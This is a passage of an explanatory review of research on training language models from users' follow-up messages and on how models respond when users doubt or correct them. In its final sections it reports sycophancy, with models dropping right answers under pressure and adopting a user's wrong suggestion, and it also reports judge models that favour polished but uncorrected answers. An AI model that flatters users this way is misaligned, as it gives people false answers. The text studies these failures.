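A rough calculation shows how detection errors and personal preferences combine. All of its inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible rather than measured on one log:

- A log contains 1,000 follow-ups.
- 15% of them are corrections.
- The detector catches 70% of the corrections.
- It also flags 10% of the other follow-ups by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
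| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Other follow-ups | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Only 105 of the 190 flags are real corrections, a precision of 55%. If 48% of those corrections apply to everyone who asks the same question, a developer who treated every flag as a general lesson would be right for about 50 of the 190, or 27%.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

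| Assumptions | Flags that are corrections | Flags that apply to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 55% | 27% |
| Only 5% of follow-ups are corrections | 27% | 13% |
| The detector raises false alarms on 2% of other follow-ups | 86% | 41% |
| The detector makes no mistakes | 100% | 48% |

Better detection helps, but under these assumptions even a perfect detector would flag more corrections that don't apply to everyone than corrections that do. To do better, a developer has to examine each correction, for instance by checking whether the original request already included the requirement or whether the user had tested the answer.

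The 48% is the least certain input. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured it on messages that a model had extracted as feedback, and some of those were probably false alarms. If so, the share among real corrections is higher. The figure may even hold for all flags, in which case 91 of the 190 would apply to everyone instead of 50.

The 810 unflagged messages look more reliable, since only 45 of them, or about 6%, are corrections. But the other 765 can't all be counted as approval. Some would come from users who disliked the answer but asked for something else without complaining, or who never noticed an error. The 1,000 follow-ups also leave out everyone who closed the window after the first answer.

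## Training models on follow-up messages

A developer can train on verdicts that are often wrong, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Systematic errors add up, though, and the model learns them.

Developers have tried three main ways of training models on follow-ups. They have rewarded or penalised an answer according to whether the user seemed pleased, rewritten the answer using the user's correction, or left the model to work out what the follow-up implies.

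### Rewarding praise and penalising complaints

The simplest approach uses only whether a follow-up is positive or negative. Liu and colleagues tested it with KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer. KTO makes the model more likely to give answers like those users praised and less likely to give answers like those they criticised.

The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and had GPT-4 score them on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones from real users. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 5.08 after training on WildChat. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS log.

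One weakness of this method is that praise is scarce. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tried an early version in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). Their program found about 174,000 pieces of feedback in the LMSYS log, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Training on a complaint about a bar chart teaches the model to avoid that chart, but not which chart to produce instead.

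KTO also applies a single label to the whole answer. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, KTO penalises the correct "YES" along with the unwanted words after it.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the marked answers are also an unrepresentative sample, because some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

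Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, got more out of polarity by adding a step. They sorted WildChat follow-ups into levels of satisfaction, discarded the unclear ones and kept 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). With these they trained a reward model, a program that predicts how well users would receive an answer. Its score adds up three probabilities:

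R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

For example, if the reward model gives an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. A reward model can score answers to requests that no user in the log made, so the training no longer depends on the logged answers. The team had Llama-3.1-8B write eight answers to each of about 20,000 new requests, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the scores came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

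The labels still depend on a debatable reading of follow-ups. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", reasoning that the user is involved enough to ask for more, while Liu and colleagues count a request for a y-axis label as a complaint. The same message could therefore be treated as positive feedback when training one model and negative feedback when training another.

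Peng's team also shows how much a few one-sided errors can matter. Users often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the labels had recorded these refusals as bad answers. The team found and corrected about 572 such cases, or 0.3% of the data, and compared reward models trained with and without the change:

| Test of the reward model | Without the correction | With the correction |
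| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The paper emphasises the first row, but the second shows a substantial cost. The corrected reward model favoured refusing harmless requests far more often.

### When the user is only being polite

Polite thanks cause the opposite error by making a failure look like a success. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly learns from such errors. A small model worked on simulated shopping tasks each day, and a second program judged each attempt by the simulated user's reaction. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts the program had accepted.

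The first version of the reader classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. Kongsilp trained the next version on more varied reactions and set its threshold so that it accepted no more than 3% of complaints in testing. It still classified polite messages from users who had given up as successes, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after learning from these messages on the first night.

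A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed close to one that learned from the true outcomes. They then slowly declined because clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work.

In a separate customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Interpreting follow-ups more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know which attempts had failed.

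Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation may arise because a model that is getting worse produces more failures for the reader to accept by mistake. But some models collapsed after a single night of bad lessons, which suggests that the failures caused much of the decline.

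### Rewriting the answer with the correction in view

A correction often states what the user wanted, and polarity training throws that away. Liu and colleagues tried to use it in three steps:

1. Find an answer that drew a complaint.
2. Give GPT-4o-mini the request, the answer and the complaint, and have it write a better answer.
3. Train a smaller model to give the better answer in reply to the original request.

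GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than the models in the logs, so training on its answers would help the smaller model even if the complaints were useless. To separate the two effects, the team also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without seeing the old answer or the complaint, and did the same for requests chosen at random. Each of these runs used 20,000 conversations.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
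| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS log** | | | | |
| Polarity only (KTO) | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Requests with complaints, fresh answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Requests with complaints, rewritten answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat log** | | | | |
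| Polarity only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, rewritten answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on fresh answers to random requests nearly doubled Mistral's MT-Bench score, so most of its improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Training on answers rewritten after seeing the user's complaint beat training on fresh answers to the same requests in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, but did worse in all four on WildBench. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before training.

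Complaints weren't much use for choosing which requests to train on, either. On WildBench, training on fresh answers to requests that drew complaints never beat training on fresh answers to random requests. On MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral, so it won two of the four comparisons, though the paper reports three.

Liu and colleagues suggest that rewritten answers teach a model to guess what the user wants but hasn't said. Such guessing might help on MT-Bench, where questions average about 90 tokens (words or parts of words), and hurt on WildBench, where requests average about 500 tokens and already spell out what the user wants.

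A comparison of the training answers fits this explanation. The team had a reward model choose between GPT-4o-mini's rewritten and fresh answers to the same requests. Given only the original request, it chose the rewritten answer 19% of the time in LMSYS and 9% in WildChat. Given the user's complaint as well, it chose the rewritten answer 48% and 44% of the time. The rewritten answers fit the users' later complaints better than their original requests, but the smaller models learned to give them in reply to the first message alone.

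### Letting a model rewrite its own answers

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, got better results from a similar idea. They had the model they were training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite its own answers. They then trained it on pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences from that user's other conversations, so it could learn that an answer suits one person without giving it to everyone.

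The baseline here is again a rewrite made without seeing the old answer or the follow-up:

| | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The gains are large, but the model made most of them without seeing users' follow-ups. Seeing them added 5.7 points on conversations with WildChat users, but about one point or less on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are standard tests of general requests.

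The gains also depended heavily on filtering. The team discarded a rewrite if a reward model trained on other people's preferences scored it below the original, and removed other pairs that looked low in quality. Training with the follow-ups gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones with filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it.

The follow-ups in this data may also not match the answers they follow. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new answers between them. A user's complaint was therefore about ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's replacement might not have had the same fault.

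Jin and colleagues ran a cleaner test in mathematics, using benchmarks with definite answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions whose errors human annotators had already located, and simulated user messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training the model on its revisions raised its average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But every complaint in the training data was justified, which isn't true of real logs.

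Both Jin's and Peng's teams found that, for the same amount of data, training on many users worked better than training on few. Jin's team compared 1,268 users with 10. One likely reason is that each user's tastes have less influence when there are more users.

### Comparing the answer with hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues train the model directly on the follow-up, without the label or the rewrite. They observe that a model can usually act on a correction once it is given one. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), compares how likely the model is to write each part of its answer before and after it is given the follow-up. Distillation means training one model to match another's predictions, and here the "teacher" is the same model with the follow-up in its input.

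For each token in the answer, the method computes a log ratio:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_before) / π(y_i | x, y_before) ]

Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, o is the follow-up, y_i is the token, and y_before is the part of the answer before it. π is the probability the model assigns to the token. To compute the numerator, the researchers add the follow-up to the prompt, describe it as a future user message, and tell the model to use it as a guide.

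If the follow-up makes a token more likely, the ratio is positive and training reinforces that token. If the follow-up makes it less likely, training penalises it. The probabilities below are invented to show how this works for "YES, water is wet", with "I said YES or NO only" as the follow-up:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
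| YES | 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because that is where the model should have stopped. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so once the model has written "YES, water", the word "is" is likely to come next whatever the user said. "YES" gets a small reward, whereas KTO would have penalised it along with the rest of the response.

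The update changes the model's behaviour when it sees only the request. Next time someone asks for YES or NO, the model should be more likely to stop after one word, without needing the complaint. On average, this has the same effect as minimising

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y_before) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_before) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method sums this divergence over the positions in the answer and holds the second set of probabilities fixed during each update.

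### Results on filtered and unfiltered logs

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two samples of about 14,000 conversations each. One came from WildFeedback, a collection of about 3% of WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The other was a random sample of WildChat.

| Benchmark | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
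| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With WildFeedback, all five scores rose. With the random sample, three rose by smaller amounts and two fell slightly. The method doesn't need labels to run, but it did better on conversations already selected for containing feedback. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

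The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, going from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Training it instead to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, which came from older ChatGPT models, lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The improvement under SDPO therefore didn't come from copying the logged answers.

The researchers also looked at follow-ups unrelated to the answer. In one example, a user gets a draft email to a teammate and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The log ratios were close to zero throughout, because knowing that the user will ask about arithmetic hardly changes how anyone would write the email, so the method didn't need a detector for changes of subject.

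Unrelated follow-ups occasionally produced weakly positive ratios, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. Kleine Buening and colleagues take this to mean that the model often treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly positive evidence about the last answer. But users also change the subject after giving up.

Peng and colleagues classed 82% of WildChat follow-ups as neutral, and about 86% of the neutral ones they checked by hand were new requests unrelated to the answer. On those figures, about 70% of all follow-ups are unrelated requests. If the training signal from these requests is slightly positive on average, training would slightly reinforce whatever the model already does, including its mistakes, and the effect could matter because such requests are so common. Training on follow-ups shuffled between conversations would show how large this effect is.

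### Corrections and continuations inside the model

This method handles unrelated follow-ups well, but related ones are harder. In another of Kleine Buening's examples, the user asks for the draft email again in a formal, professional tone. The ratios are strongly negative for informal words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just", and the researchers expect the model to write work emails more formally in future.

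That would be a good lesson if the first draft was too casual for the request. But suppose the user asked for a friendly email, got one, and then wanted a formal version for their manager. The informal words suited the first request, but the model would probably still assign them a lower probability with the second message in view, and training would penalise them.

The ratio measures how the answer would have differed if the model had been given the follow-up in advance. Because it doesn't measure whether the original answer should have accounted for the follow-up, a correction and a continuation can produce the same update.

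Sometimes this is harmless. If a user asks for a y-axis label, training makes the model more likely to label its axes, which is an improvement whether the user was complaining or preparing a slide. With the vegan pasta recipe, training does harm even though the follow-up is a correction. Whether a good answer would have anticipated a message may matter more for training than whether the message is a correction.

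The judgement that an annotator or a detector would have made is implicit in the model's estimate of how much the follow-up should change each word. Developers can inspect these estimates token by token, but they have no label to check and no "unclear" category.

The paper's theoretical argument leaves the same question open. It shows that the method maximises the user's hidden satisfaction if users choose their messages in a certain idealised way and the model updates on them by Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the ratio for a whole answer would be

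π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

where p is the probability that the user sends the follow-up. Taken literally, this would reward the wrong answers. Suppose users write "I said YES or NO only" after 30% of full-sentence answers but after only 10% of answers overall. The ratio is then 3, and its log is about +1.1, so the complaint would reinforce the full sentence. After all, the complaint is evidence that the model wrote one. The method works in practice because the prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance, and the model follows it like an instruction.

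Confusion about who a lesson applies to does less damage when only one person's preferences matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. However, the same language model played both the user and the judge, and it was instructed to comment only on those preferences, whereas real follow-ups are rarely so consistent.

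### Bringing the classifier back

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines hindsight with labels. A separate judge model reads each answer and the message after it, and votes several times on whether the answer was good, bad or neither. If the message contains a meaningful correction, the judge also writes a short hint, and the trained model's probabilities with and without the hint give the same kind of token-by-token signal as in SDPO. Otherwise, training uses only the vote.

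OpenClaw-RL adds this check because requiring a hint from every message produces poor hints that make training unstable. In simulations with users from different professions, its model adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. But the judge still has to tell corrections from continuations, and OpenClaw-RL assumes that a user who asks again is dissatisfied.

Research on mathematics has found other problems with self-distillation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model that has learned to sound more confident becomes its own teacher and trains itself to sound more confident still. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO can suppress words like "wait" and "hmm", which models use when they reconsider. It also reports that the score of a version of Qwen3-8B without instruction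 training dropped to zero within 20 steps of SDPO.

In these experiments the teacher generally sees extra material about a maths problem, not a user's reply, so the failures may not carry over to follow-ups. But *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which the teacher couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and strongly favoured whatever reference solution it had been given. If the same is true of follow-ups, a user who wrongly insists that the princess is Ariel would make the model more likely to answer "Ariel", which is one way training on feedback could produce sycophancy.

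### Noisy feedback or biased judges?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame Liu's mixed results on the judges rather than the feedback, and published their evidence in September 2026. They had two existing models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. They didn't train any models.

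One set of tests used planted errors. The researchers took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and made four faulty versions of each, for example by swapping a key name or reversing a condition in code. They also generated short user complaints that explained the fix. The other set used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, which a model had judged relevant to anyone asking the same question.

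| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even vague feedback helped with the planted errors. A complaint that named the problem without giving the solution raised the rate by about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Saying only that something was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

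Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. On real conversations, it rated the revision made without feedback better 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, and the one made with feedback better 33% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 52% and 35%. The rest were ties.

That could be fair if both revisions fixed the problem and one was better written. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other hadn't:

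| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem | Number | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the faulty version at least 96% of the time. Revisions change many things at once, though, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as formatting and tone. The judge seems to have favored the more polished style and overlooked the errors.

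To test this, the team polished the answers first and then applied the feedback. The judge still tended to prefer answers that had been polished twice without feedback. In 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble judging an error it couldn't have found alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 88% of the time if it could fix the error without the feedback, and 72% if it needed the feedback. Some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, the usual judges would undervalue the corrections that teach a model the most.

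### How far the reply answers Liu

The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. A human annotator checked a sample of the model's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error, and agreement was high (kappa = 0.81). For 63 verdicts on real conversations, kappa was only 0.24.

A kappa of 0.24 leaves a lot of room for error. If the sample was an even mix of the four real-data conditions, about 60% of the model's verdicts would have been "fixed". If the annotator gave that verdict equally often, the model and the annotator would agree on about 52% of cases by chance. With that kappa, they would actually have agreed on about 63% and disagreed on more than a third. The annotator may have been wrong in some of those disagreements, since the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects.

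The rise from 70% to 89% could come from mistakes that favored revisions written with feedback, but not from random mistakes in the verdicts, which would shrink the difference between revisions with and without feedback. The model that checked the revisions read the user's feedback and decided whether each revision addressed it, and only one of the two revisions had been written to do that. On real data, the rise shows that models follow feedback when they see it. It is weaker evidence that the answers improved, since the user may have been mistaken or may have said only "that's wrong".

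The evidence of judge bias on real conversations is weaker still. A case belongs among those the revision with feedback should win only if two verdicts are right, one on each revision. Many of the 215 and 274 cases may not belong there, and in those the judge could have been right to prefer the other answer. The evidence from planted errors doesn't have this problem, but the bias there is smaller and appears mainly with Gemini 3 Flash.

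Judge bias could explain why Liu's reward model didn't prefer the rewritten answers even when given the complaint, but it less clearly explains the losses on WildBench. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, and models trained on rewritten answers did well on MT-Bench, so the bias would have to affect WildBench, the harder benchmark, much more. That is possible if judges overlook problems they couldn't fix themselves, but Liu's own explanation, that the training encouraged models to guess at users' unstated wishes, fits the scores equally well.

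An experiment that trained models on both kinds of revision and had people compare the models' answers would address the disagreement directly. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, ten people preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 73% of the time, but the published win rate doesn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites without follow-ups. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people compare their revisions on a small scale and found the task too difficult, because the annotators had to find small errors in long answers on subjects they often didn't know.

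## How models respond when users correct them

Annotators and judge models interpret a follow-up after the conversation is over. The model in the conversation has to interpret it before replying, because its reply depends on whether the user is correcting the model, doubting it or carrying on.

"No, I meant totals" tells the model what to do, but "Are you sure?" doesn't. Suppose a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, gets "Elsa" and writes "Are you sure?" The user could be doing at least three things, and each calls for a different reply:

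| What the user may be doing | A good reply | A poor reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting the answer politely | "Elsa is the one who becomes queen. If you meant her younger sister, that's Anna." | "Yes, I'm sure." |
| Asking for grounds | "Yes. Elsa is crowned queen early in the film." | An apology and a different name |
| Testing whether the model backs down | The same answer, unless a fresh check finds a fault | "You're right, it's Ariel." |

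A model usually can't tell which of these the user means, but in every case it can start by working through the question again, including what the question meant. If it opens with an apology instead, it admits a mistake it may not have made. When it does find a mistake, it can say what has changed. Otherwise it can keep the answer, give its reasons and ask what looked wrong.

A user's doubt, if it comes without a reason, is also weak evidence of an error. In Huang's study of WildChat, users pushed back only a little more often when the system was wrong to challenge their views than when it was right to. At those rates, if 95% of a model's answers were right, a doubted answer would have about a 6% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for answers in general. The rates come from disagreements about users' opinions and beliefs, so they may not hold for other questions. If they do hold, a model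 should check a doubted answer before changing it.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Lachenmaier and colleagues measured what models actually do. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems with a solution and 2,600 without one, then challenged every answer with each of their three follow-ups. The one that proposed another number always suggested 36, which was never the right answer. These are the results for the solvable problems, with ranges across the three follow-ups:

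| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled 70B version) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | At most 62.1% |

No model was good at both keeping its right answers and correcting its wrong ones. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers but also most of their wrong ones, while DeepSeek readily changed both. Claude made so few mistakes on these problems that its correction rates represent only about 6 to 12 corrected answers.

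DeepSeek's willingness to change its answers could greatly lower or raise its accuracy, depending on whether the problem is solvable. Based on the published rates, "Are you sure?" would lower its accuracy on solvable problems from 95% to about 57%. On unsolvable problems, where the right response is to say that there is no answer, the same question would raise its accuracy from 18% to between 53% and 59%. An appendix to the paper lists DeepSeek's average accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups as only 37%, but that can't be right if it kept at least 56.6% of its right answers.

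The paper's title calls Claude a "second-guesser", which fits its behaviour on the unsolvable problems better. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of them. It also corrected only 13% of wrong answers to these problems, compared with at least 34% with the other two follow-ups. A suggested number seems to have made Claude less likely to identify the problem as unsolvable.

All five models are now old, and the most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The table is therefore better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current products behave.

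### When a second look helps

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for whether challenging a model makes it more accurate. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model drops after a challenge, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore helps only if a is below c / (c + k). The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it can lose when challenged. For DeepSeek on the solvable problems, "Are you sure?" gives a k of 0.434 and a c of roughly 0.66, so the break-even point is about 60%. DeepSeek's accuracy was 95%, well above that.

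Lee also found that the result depends on how much the model can write before it commits to an answer. He asked small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC, a test of school science. After each answer, he sent "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the reply to 96 or 1,024 tokens:

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
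| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

When the models had room to reason, they corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Luck alone doesn't explain the corrections, because each question had four options, and a model that abandoned every wrong answer and guessed among the other three would have corrected only a third of its mistakes.

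A model can also apologize or agree with a correction without abandoning its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. Someone who judged the replies by their first words would greatly overestimate how often the model changed its answer.

Making a model less likely to change its answers doesn't by itself make it more accurate, at least when its replies are short. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it dropping right answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time. The adjustment eliminated these errors, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

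Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less hopeful result for short factual questions. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when first asked again, asking several more times fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording. But the models also abandoned many right answers when the user supplied a plausible wrong one, so they were often just following the user's answer.

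The two findings are compatible because a model can redo a calculation or compare four options, but thinking for longer may not help if it can't recall who wrote a song. Tran also asked for brief answers and selected errors that had survived one repeat of the question, which made them harder to fix. When a user asks "Are you sure?" about a fact the model can't recall, the model needs to look the answer up or tell the user that it can't check. When Tran gave the model a retrieved sentence, it fixed 67–76% of persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't (16% under a second scoring method).

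### What newer models do

Models may have become less likely to change their answers when a user only expresses doubt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 4–11% for a more recent set of models. The tasks differed, so some of the improvement may not be real. A false claim changed far more of the newer models' answers than doubt did, at 15–34%.

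Changing an answer to please a user who is wrong is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether the same models give in to different kinds of pressure. Their eleven models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In one set of tests, each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. The user then either stated the opposite view or questioned the verdict without offering another. The researchers subtracted the changes that happened when the user applied no pressure at all:

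| Model | Extra changes after an opposing view (points) | Extra changes after a mild challenge (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini looks very sycophantic when the user says "I think it was wrong" but fairly steady when the user only asks it to reconsider, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the opposite pattern. A single score for how easily a model gives in would hide these differences.

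An opposing opinion also had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model had no consistent verdict than on stories where it had given the same verdict in all 21 earlier attempts. Some flexibility is reasonable when a question is close, but Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often under pressure even on the stories where it had always given the same one.

These stories have no agreed right answer, so a changed answer could be an improvement. Huang and Zhang therefore ran a second test on six of the models, using arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to 70–91% for four of the six civil messages, and at least 84.6% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. The model abandoned wrong answers much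 more often than right ones.

By contrast, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 98% of the time when the user stated an opposing view and the model replied without visible working. Overall, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models would look changeable if judged by the number of changed answers, but only Sonnet 4.6 was using the user's doubt to check its work.

The researchers ran most of the models with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. Lee's results suggest that models might do better if they could reason more, though his models were much smaller.

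A model's skill at a task does not reliably predict how it handles a mistaken user. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to problems about forces in structures, along with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. The gap between the best and worst models was 52.0 percentage points, compared with 32.5 when they solved the problems themselves. Weaker models sometimes failed because they couldn't solve the problem, but other models solved it on their own and then rejected the student's correct solution.

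### When the model misread the request

A user who writes "No, I mean the younger sister" gives the model more information than one who writes "Are you sure?" The model has to use that information to reinterpret the original question and answer it again.

GPT-3 handled corrections poorly. Balaraman and colleagues compared its answer after a correction with its answer to the same question worded clearly from the start. The two answers matched in only 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten example corrections. Without the examples, GPT-3 answered "unknown" to 230 corrections, although it could answer the clear versions of those questions.

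This measure is so strict that "Ministry of Information" didn't match "British Ministry of Information". It also measures consistency, so two identical wrong answers would count as a success. But GPT-3 seems to have been better at interpreting corrections than at using them in its answers. When the researchers showed it example corrections and asked it to rewrite the original question, two of them rated its rewrites at 4.56 out of 5 for avoiding the misunderstanding.

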